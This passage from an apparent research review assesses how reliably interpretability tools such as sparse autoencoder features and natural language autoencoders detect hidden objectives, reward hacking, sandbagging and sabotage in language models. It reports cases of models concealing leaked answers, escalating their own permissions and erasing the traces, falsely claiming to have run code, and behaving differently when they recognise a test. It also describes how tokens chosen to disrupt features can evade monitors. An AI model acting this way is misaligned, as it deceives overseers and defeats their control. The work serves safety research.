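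Training several SAEs would show whether the monitored feature appears in each one. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often across runs, with little loss of explained variance. A safety monitor might instead need the features that recur least, because those that appear in only one run may include the rare ones it is supposed to track.

Most of these tests need labelled examples of the behaviour, and a developer who has them can train a probe to use as the monitor. SAEs are most useful where no examples exist, such as for a form of deception that nobody has anticipated, but there the developer cannot measure the miss rate. A census of concepts like the one for London boroughs is similarly limited to concepts that researchers can name. A dictionary for one layer may also miss concepts that the model spreads over several layers. Templeton and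 colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. They had no estimate of the total and did not know how they would recognise a complete dictionary.

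## Audits in which labelled features helped to find a real fault

Feature labels have their best record in audits, where researchers search a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from auditing games like those Grosse proposed, in which auditors must find a model organism's fault without being told what it is.

### A hidden objective

In March 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues published the results of an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring that guides its training, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four human teams found the objective.

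Human auditors can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes AI agents that replayed it many times. Each agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. The agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. In one published example, an agent used interpretability tools to hypothesise that its target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it.

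Anthropic reported that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both "key to winning", so the success can't be credited to feature labels alone. Outside auditors would struggle to repeat it because they can generally only send prompts and read replies (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*). Anthropic developed its agents on the same game it used to test them, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

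### One feature among 2.1 million

OpenAI's main example is a fault called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. For instance, after OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

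Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with an SAE that had 2.1 million features. They ran 44 prompts that tend to bring out bad behaviour through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. Ten features caused the most misaligned replies while keeping incoherent replies to 10% or less.

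The most powerful of these was tenth in the original ranking. It activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made GPT-4o reply like a comically evil character, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the kinds of training data they examined.

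Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad data. When 5% of the examples were bad, the feature's activation had already risen substantially, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. The score rose above zero only when bad examples reached 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code.

Each mixture produced a separate model, so this was early in the amount of bad data, not in time. It is also unclear whether the models trained on 5% bad data had a fault that the 44 prompts missed or the feature merely reflected the bad examples. A model that OpenAI had trained to cheat on coding tasks provides better evidence. It also scored 0% on the main evaluation, but the feature was more active than before, and other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

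Wang and colleagues describe their audit as relatively straightforward. They already knew about the fault, had prompts that brought it out, and were comparing models before and after brief fine-tuning. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without those prompts, the toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm were still in the top 100. A person could read 100 labels in an afternoon, but would still need prompts that reveal the fault to confirm that a feature causes it.

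### What the labels contributed

OpenAI interpreted its features only after steering had shown which ones mattered, so its study is stronger evidence for the usefulness of features than of labels. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used labels earlier. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and listed the 200 features whose activation had risen most for each subject. Most had labels unrelated to alignment. The researchers picked about 30 candidates per model from these lists, and from similar lists of features whose activation had fallen, by looking for labels about topics such as jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or refusal.

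They then steered three of the models with 50 features drawn at random from the same lists. For each feature, they measured the highest misalignment rate it could cause without making more than 10% of replies incoherent. The table gives the average of these rates.

| Model | Features chosen by label | Features chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
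| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

This is good evidence that labels help researchers decide where to look. The size of a feature's rise did not predict whether steering with it would work, so the ranking alone could not have done the same job. In the fourth model, Gemma 3 27B, a feature for jailbreaks that demand an "evil" assistant produced misaligned replies 62% of the time, whereas fine-tuning had produced at most 35%. (The researchers tried extra steering strengths for promising features, which may have favoured the chosen group a little.)

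Even so, only 20% of the candidates caused misalignment. The other labels sounded relevant, but steering with their features did not have the effect.

Choosing by label can also miss the feature that matters most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, argue that the features whose activation changes most need not cause the fault. They instead estimated how much each feature contributed to a particular reply:

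δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ)((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and dᵢ is the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how quickly the reply becomes less probable as the activation changes. The score is high when the activation lies unusually far along dᵢ and moving it further in that direction would make the reply more probable. The researchers averaged the score over the prompt's tokens, then subtracted the average for a good reply from the average for a bad reply to the same prompt.

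They applied this method to a model with emergent misalignment and to one that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. The same feature ranked first in both cases, and steering with it had the largest effect on both faults. GPT-5 summarised the texts that activated it most as "long-form political argumentation", but described the replies it produced under steering as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". An auditor with only the first description would have had little reason to investigate this feature.

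### Labels compared with reading outputs

A label may be useful and still tell an auditor nothing they couldn't learn by talking to the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to confess it. An AI agent questioned the model, with or without an extra tool, and then submitted ten guesses about the behaviour. It did this 16 times on each model with each tool.

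The SAE tool processed 50 general prompts and collected the labels of the 50 most active features at each token. A language model removed labels about syntax and dropped tokens whose features had no common theme, and the agent read the rest.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. It had a helper model write many varied text openings and collected the target's continuations. SAEs provided "little benefit" for any of the four types of training used to plant and conceal the behaviours.

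Some successes do not show up in the average. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one such model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. Sheshadri and colleagues report that typical labels, such as "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks", prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent did better still with two of the tools that only read outputs, succeeding in 15 runs with each.

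In other cases the agent had a good lead but did not follow it up. One model secretly wrote code that gave the expected answers to a programming test without solving the problem. The SAE tool returned features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable auditor might have made better use of the labels.

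Cywiński and colleagues found a similar ranking of methods with models that kept a secret, such as a word, a coded instruction or the user's gender. Feature labels generally helped a small AI auditor guess the secret, but a list of the words closest to the model's internal activity helped more, and methods that used only text worked best. One of these was to write the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. The text-only methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender.

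Features can also describe differences between the outputs of two models. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) ran both models' replies through a separate model with an SAE, and compared the results with a language model's description of the differences. Both methods detected that one fine-tuned model gave harmful advice. The language model's description stated this directly, while the SAE method reported more connecting words in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. Neither method detected another model's hidden assumption that the user was a woman, because its replies to the test prompts didn't show it. Kempf and colleagues think the model's own activations could have revealed the assumption, and this possibility remains the best reason to look inside a model.

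### When a wrong label goes unnoticed

The model that was sceptical of AI regulation shows how an auditor can use an unreliable label. Features labelled with AI governance are active on unrelated prompts, so the auditor suspects that the model has unusual views on the subject, asks it about particular laws, and reads the answers. The evidence then comes from the answers. If the label was wrong, the answers will be unremarkable and the auditor will have wasted a few questions. Similarly, four-fifths of the candidates that Vetter and colleagues chose failed, but steering exposed the failures, and the remaining fifth were enough to show how the fault worked.

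If the features labelled with AI governance do not activate, the auditor has no hypothesis to test. Anyone who wants to confirm that the model has no bias has to test it as if the features did not exist, and the evidence will come from those tests. If nobody runs them, a wrong label goes unnoticed, and the developer may keep trusting it for the next model. An auditor who had investigated an active feature and found nothing would have learned to distrust its label.

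An accurate label doesn't solve this problem. Cywiński and colleagues found that a secret-keeping model, when asked directly for its secret, could refuse without drawing on the secret internally. Even a perfect feature for the secret would then have been inactive, although the model still had the secret.

A drop in a feature's activity can give an auditor a lead if the feature is normally active, because there is a normal level to compare it with. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that several features for helpful assistants became less active after training on bad advice, and that these features help cause good behaviour. Vetter and colleagues saw a similar drop in features for refusals and for the model's identity as an assistant, and turning such features back up could reduce misalignment. An auditor can't look for such a drop in a deception feature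 that is supposed to be off in an honest model, because that feature has no normal activity.

An audit that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety, even with the best tools. If an auditor finds the fault in 58% of faulty models and never reports one in a sound model, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.42, or about 2.4, in favour of the model being sound. For the pooled agents that found the hidden objective 42% of the time, the ratio would be about 1.7. Both figures are upper limits, because any false accusations would lower them. AuditBench can't be used to measure how often its agent would accuse a sound model, since every model in it has a fault and the agent always has to submit ten guesses.

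### Planted faults and forewarned auditors

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find by reading a model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activity, whereas a fault that arises naturally may be more diffuse. Cywiński and colleagues had this problem when they first trained two of their three kinds of model without any unrelated conversations. The models' activations became biased towards their secrets, which made methods that read activations look unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. To correct this, they added ten unrelated conversations for every example that taught the secret.

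*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., August 2026) tested such methods on behaviour that nobody had planted. The researchers had an AI system find odd behaviour, such as a coding error, in ordinary transcripts and then edit the prompt to see what made the behaviour more or less common. A second AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with SAE features than with the transcript alone. Two other tools that turn activations into text, one of them a natural language autoencoder, didn't help either. The researchers had chosen all three because they had helped in earlier games with fine-tuned models.

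The tools' descriptions usually covered both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never included a claim that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only "suggestive evidence". Their test does not directly measure how well labels work in audits, because the behaviours were mostly simple and the predictor already knew what they were. An auditor looking for an unknown fault might still benefit from a label that names it.

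Auditors in these games also know that the model has a fault, which makes even weak leads worth following. Suppose one lead in five is right when a model has a fault, and that sound models produce as many leads. If only one model in 50 has a fault, then only one lead in 250 is right. Wrong labels still only waste time, but a developer with many models to check may not have time to follow every lead.

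Games that include sound models are a fairer test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three of five models to sabotage Anthropic's work. They gave a human researcher reports and transcripts from an automated agent's conversations with all five. The researcher identified all five correctly within two hours without using features, although the agent's own summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide its sabotage. Labels could easily mislead an auditor in such a game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute game about deliberate underperformance. After the game, the researchers found suspicious labels among the top features of the underperforming models, but the top feature of an ordinary Llama model on the same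 tests also had a label about refusing requests.

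## Whether labels survive false training, altered inputs and changed models

An explanation score measures how well a label predicted activations on one set of texts in one version of a model. A safety case later relies on that label for texts that other people choose, and usually for a model that has been trained further. It also assumes that a high score means the label is true. A 2026 experiment tested this assumption by training a system to explain activations with false statements.

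### Turning an activation into a paragraph

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary of features with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models for this, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one of the words in its prompt and writes a short explanation of it. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training tries to make the rebuilding error small:

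error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

variance explained = 1 − error ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes the explanations with the smallest reconstruction error more likely.

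Reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the explanation is readable or true. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore use a "warm start" before reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a model reading them would be "thinking about", and both halves of the NLA learn from these descriptions. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer writing in a similar style. The finished NLAs for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

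Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on the model from the hidden-objective game, which secretly exploits flaws in its training scores. An AI auditor had to find this motive without access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in under 3% without one. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, one of its odd habits, and then read an explanation that linked the habit to known biases in the scoring. An SAE trained on generic text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive behind it.

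An NLA can evidently reach some concepts that a dictionary lacks, but its failure to mention a concept is still weak evidence that the concept is absent. If an auditor fails in 85% of runs, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.2. The result also depends on the choice of layer, since an NLA trained just before the middle of the model mentioned the motive and one trained two-thirds of the way through did not.

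In a staged test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, suspicion of a test appeared more often in the model's written responses than in the NLA explanations. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but the suspicion was missing even from explanations of tokens right beside where the model wrote it. Sampling is hard to avoid because each explanation takes about 500 tokens to generate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

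The explanations also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, even though deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Anthropic advises reading the explanations for themes and confirming findings by other methods. An auditor can check an invented quotation against the text, but has no such record for checking a claim about the model's reasoning.

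### An NLA trained on false statements

In the summer of 2026, researchers examined how much an NLA's explanations depend on the summaries used for its warm start. They used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and changed only the summaries, which Claude wrote.

Reinforcement learning soon removed useless additions from the explanations. When every summary ended with Cato the Elder's call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared from all explanations within the first 100 of about 780 steps. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into the body of the summaries, only 0.6% of explanations mentioned the city after 200 steps. Explanations have a length limit, and these additions take up space without helping the reconstructor tell one activation from another.

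False statements lasted much longer. The researchers asked Claude to write a related but entirely false summary of each text. They trained one NLA on these summaries and another on normal ones. They had Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and judge each claim against the text. They called a claim "plausible" if it was true of the text, because nobody knows what is true of the underlying computation.

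| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs' shares of plausible claims differ by a factor of eleven, although their final scores differ by only 0.02. A developer who saw only the scores would have had no reason to prefer either one. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less truthful as its score rose.

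The researchers suggest two reasons why false explanations could still produce accurate reconstructions. One is that most of the accuracy may come from a small part of the explanation. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write only falsehoods, and the final paragraph of an NLA explanation is about the last token. An NLA trained on final paragraphs alone still explained 67% of the variance. The other reason is that Claude's false statements follow a pattern. If Claude tended to describe texts about dogs as being about cats, for example, the reconstructor could learn to turn "cats" into an activation about dogs.

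Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, the researchers used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic, and a language model judged the claims. Larger NLAs can do better. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details were plausible, even though that NLA explained only 61% of the variance, less than either Qwen NLA. The false summaries were also deliberate, so the experiment shows that an NLA can score well while giving false explanations, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

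### What the score rewards

Ordinary training produces many of them. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of their claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three models themselves, an index of false claims and writing faults rose along with reconstruction quality, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. (The Claude NLAs showed no such rise in false claims, so the trend may depend on the model.)

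The explanations were still useful. A language model given only an explanation could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But one explanation, for a text that gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, contained three wrong names.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the error formula. With activations scaled to length 1, the squared error of a guess u is 2 − 2(h · u). After reading explanation z, the best possible guess points towards μ(z), the average of all the activations that could have produced z, and leaves an expected error of:

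lowest error = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

Suppose an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. An explanation that narrows this to "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities, but east and west still average to zero, so the lowest possible error remains 2 and training does not reward the explanation. Lek and colleagues tried a training objective that does reward such information. It reduced unsupported claims in all three models, but 61% to 73% of claims were still unsupported.

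A single false claim also lowers the reconstruction score very little. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) altered 1,517 claims in one of the released NLA's explanations, one at a time, and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of them. The test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Reconstruction still worked after the explanations were paraphrased but not after their content words were removed, which suggests that the score depends mainly on an explanation's general subject.

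Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a released reconstructor to compare explanations of an activation. The reconstructor ranked the autoencoder's own explanation above explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%.

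The reconstruction was already about 22° from the real activation. Changing one word in the explanation moved the reconstruction by about 1.6°, nearly at right angles to the existing error, so the error grew only to about √(22² + 1.6²), or 22.06°. One weakness of the experiment is that it treats the original explanation as true. If most claims in the released Qwen NLA are false, as Lek and colleagues found, some of the changed claims were probably false already, and there was no reason to expect the originals to give better reconstructions in those cases.

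*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises the general problem that an explanation can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator will treat an NLA explanation as testimony and the absence of one as exoneration.

These findings apply only in part to SAE labels. An NLA's reconstructor trains alongside the verbalizer and can learn what the verbalizer's false statements stand for. The model that scores an SAE label usually has no such training, so the label "cats" on a feature for dogs would score badly. But a high score does not guarantee that an SAE label is correct either. Šekrst and Geld point out that explanation scores cannot distinguish what a feature responds to from something that usually accompanies it, and that a high-scoring label may fail when the data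 change.

Denamganaï recommends testing an explanation against equally specific rivals. For a feature labelled "harmful intent", a developer could check whether "fictional villains" predicts its activations equally well. The developer also has to consider whether to trust the labeller. *Modelling the oversight of deceptive interpretability agents* reports that language models acting as labellers have produced misleading labels that scored 0.82, against 0.96 for accurate ones. An explanation score cannot rule out a misleading label, so a label in a safety case needs a separate test, such as the feature's detection rate on known episodes.

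### Small changes to the input

A label that is accurate on ordinary text can fail when someone deliberately changes the text. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed single tokens in short prompts and recorded which features were active in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.

Li and colleagues found that replacing a word with a synonym changed about 30% of the most active features but never switched on or off any of the individual features they had selected. Tokens chosen to disrupt the features left an overlap of only about 20% to 30% with the original input's most active features. These tokens could also switch over 60% of the selected features, or about 90% when the aim was to turn a feature off. Several features that the researchers turned off had clear, consistent labels on Neuronpedia.

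The information about the prompt mostly survived the changes. Linear probes on the raw activations detected broad properties, such as whether a prompt was harmful, almost as well as before, and their miss rates rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. This comparison favours the probes, because changing one token rarely changes a prompt's broad properties, while a feature may respond to just the altered word. The prompts were also only 5 to 30 tokens long, so a single token mattered more than it would in a long conversation.

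The contrast between synonyms and chosen tokens illustrates why average accuracy cannot support a worst-case claim. Suppose a behaviour can occur in several ways. Way i makes up a share pᵢ of the test episodes, and the feature detects a fraction dᵢ of them:

average detection rate = Σᵢ pᵢ dᵢ

worst-case detection rate = the smallest dᵢ

If a behavior can occur in 100 equally common ways and the feature always detects all but one of them, its average detection rate is 99%. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of up to 100, provided that the ways occur in the same proportions in real use. If someone who knows about the gap always chooses the undetected way, the ratio is 1. Collecting more episodes in the same proportions would only measure the 99% more precisely, and the average would still leave out any way that nobody thought of.

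Grosse's claim that a model will be unable to commit sabotage unnoticed is about the lowest detection rate dᵢ. A developer who makes this claim has to have a red team vary the inputs to search for failures, then report the lowest detection rate the team found and how much effort it spent. The true minimum may be lower, because a better search could find a worse case.

### Changes to the model after labelling

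Developers often keep training a model after they have built and labelled a dictionary for it. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, separately on four tasks and ran the original SAEs on the results. The raw activations barely seemed to change, and their cosine similarity to the originals stayed at or above 0.96. The feature activations changed much more, especially in a late layer, where similarity fell to 0.557 after training on logical inference and to 0.707 after safety training. Some of the disrupted features were unrelated to the task.

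Two activations of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length (√(2 − 2 × 0.96) ≈ 0.28). Because a feature turns on only above a threshold, a shift of that size can turn many features near their thresholds on or off.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics mainly affected a small subset of features. A change in a feature's activity doesn't prove that its label has become wrong, since the model may be using the concept more or less than before.

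Compressing a model can make features activate less often even when the behaviour they are supposed to detect has not changed. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports experiments on pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero. After the researchers removed the smallest half of Gemma 3 1B's weights, the original SAE still explained about 92% of the variance in the activations, but the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5. With another pruning method, it stayed at 11.0. A developer who checked only the reconstruction after the first kind of pruning could have mistaken the drop in feature activity for a drop in the behaviour itself.

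Outdated detectors can often be repaired. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), monitors had deteriorated enough to need repair in 111 of 216 tests on updated models. Monitors for private information deteriorated most, losing 0.13 to 0.15 of AUC. Performance recovered in all 111 cases when the researchers mapped the new activations back towards the old ones, which required no labelled examples. Dingeto found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps but recovered fully after such a realignment, so the information was evidently still there in a different form. These results are for probes, and SAE features may be harder to restore because each has its own threshold. NLAs also appear to work on fine-tuned versions of the model they were trained for, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they did not study this carefully.

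After every update, including compression, a developer therefore has to re-measure a feature's detection and false alarm rates on the exact version that people will use, and recompute label scores from the new activations. As an easy first check, the developer can run a fixed set of transcripts through each new version and compare the results. The developer still needs new episodes in which the updated model itself misbehaves.

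### Training that uses features as a reward

Fine-tuning usually changes features as a side effect, but developers can also train a model on its own internal signals. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this at Goodfire in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucinations, the false facts that language models make up. They call the signals features but read them with probes rather than an SAE.

Some of the probes detect factual claims in the answers of Gemma 3 12B and estimate whether each is false. When a claim looks doubtful, the model must keep, retract or correct it, and other probes score any retraction or correction. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of that reduction, 35 percentage points came from inserting corrections into an answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.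 Another 13 came from fixing or retracting false claims, and the remaining 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for a large language model with web search.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could earn a higher reward only by writing something different, because changes in its own activations didn't count. After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, though Prasad and colleagues think it plausible that further optimisation would change this. The probes for detecting false claims, which played no part in the reward, caught 56% to 61% of the trained model's hallucinations. Even at 61%, the absence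 of a flag favours a claim's being true by a likelihood ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

Training directly against a probe carries a greater risk. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues, so it also tests probes that are refitted as the model changes. Average accuracy before training is again a poor guide, because training favours whatever raises the reward, including any kind of case that the probe scores wrongly.

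A developer who has trained on a feature, or on a closely related signal, needs to measure the feature's detection rate again. The test episodes should come from the trained model, and someone should identify the misbehaviour in them without using the feature. It also helps to keep a second detector out of training. If the feature stops activating but the second detector still finds the misbehaviour as often as before, the developer can no longer count the feature's inactivity as evidence of safety.

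## How Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 model reports use features

Anthropic publishes two kinds of document in which interpretability evidence bears on a real decision. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests the company ran on it. A risk report assesses how likely the company's models are to contribute to a catastrophe. In these documents, interpretability can give researchers a lead on where to look, in which case a wrong label does little harm. It can also explain an event they already know about, or support a conclusion alongside other evidence. A wrong label is most serious when interpretability is a premise, because the conclusion fails without it.

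### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test, so it may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. According to Tim Hua, who was working on a similar project, Anthropic found that the model became more aware of tests during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. He also reports that SAE features related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", became active more often. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that such features activated on a series of emails designed to elicit blackmail from the model.

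The researchers then steered the model away from these features. They also steered it along directions computed from pairs of contrasting phrases, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. Anthropic measured the effects in honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and in longer audit conversations. The model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Even then, according to Transformer, it was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

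Steering can indicate how the model would have behaved if it had not recognised the test, which nobody can learn from the labels alone. The measured effect could be too small or too large. If the chosen features capture only part of the model's awareness of the test, some awareness remains after steering and the true effect is larger. If steering disturbs the model in other ways, as random steering did in the Zenity Labs blackmail experiment, some of the extra misbehaviour comes from that disturbance. Using contrasting phrases does avoid errors from mislabelled features.

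The active features also gave Anthropic a reason to put less trust in the model's good behaviour during the company's own tests, and Anthropic published that reason.

The problem recurred in later models. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's warning that further internal and external analysis suggested the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use, although this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

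### Features that were active during known misconduct

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, made more use of labelled features than the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of outside notes on the card, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its feature labels included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass", "rootkit/backdoor" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers used gradients to find the features that mattered to a given action. Gradients were the more reliable guide to a feature's effect in the experiments by Guo, Li and Chen.

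In one case, an early version of the model ran an overly broad database query and saw answers it was not supposed to have. It submitted the leaked value but widened its stated confidence interval so that the result would not look implausibly precise. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same set of notes, lists the features active at the time, whose labels referred to rationalising theft, avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation. A tool that turns activations into text also produced a description of a plan to cheat while keeping "plausible deniability". Anthropic did not observe this behaviour in the final version, and was fairly confident that it came from attempts to complete users' tasks by unwanted means rather than from a hidden goal.

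In another case, an early version injected code into a file to give itself permission to edit something off limits, then removed the traces and described the removal as innocent tidying. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active.

The transcripts alone show what the model did in both cases. The features provide evidence about whether it did so knowingly, which matters because a model that tidies a file by habit needs a different correction from one that is hiding what it did. But a feature labelled "concealment" might be active whenever code deletes something, even during harmless maintenance. To rule this out, a researcher would compare how often the feature activates on deletions with and without a motive to hide them. The written description agreed with the labels, which gives them some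 support, but both tools use the same activations and could both be responding to the subject of the task.

Anthropic also used features to search for misconduct it did not yet know about. According to *Section 4b* of the notes, an automated pipeline sampled transcripts during post-training and monitored features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception, awareness of tests and distress. This is the use most similar to the monitoring in Anthropic's 2024 sketch.

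### From labels to written explanations

By mid-2026, Anthropic had switched to natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in a paragraph of text, for much of this work. In June it reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware it was breaking the rules.

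Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes the procedure in more detail. An AI investigator, itself a Claude model, reviewed transcripts with an NLA and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups. Among the ten patterns in the card are:

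- leaving out a caveat that the model considered important;
- complying with a request even though it believed it was being tested on whether it would refuse;
- reasoning at length about a harmful action that it seemed to have already decided to take;
- representing the user as having approved an action the user never asked for.

In one example, the model was coding without any way to run code. It rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, produced two versions, and told the user that in its runs the second "wins decisively", though it had run neither. The NLA's explanations at those words described the passage as a made-up account of an experiment. The transcript already shows that the claim was false, so the explanations add only that the model apparently represented it as false, which makes an honest mistake less likely.

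In the other example, the model behaved well. Over many simulated months, it talked with a user who had become dependent on it and kept directing the user towards friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the explanations repeatedly described the conversation as a scored exercise. Much later, the model's reasoning briefly raised the possibility that the scenario was a test, which provides some independent confirmation of the explanations.

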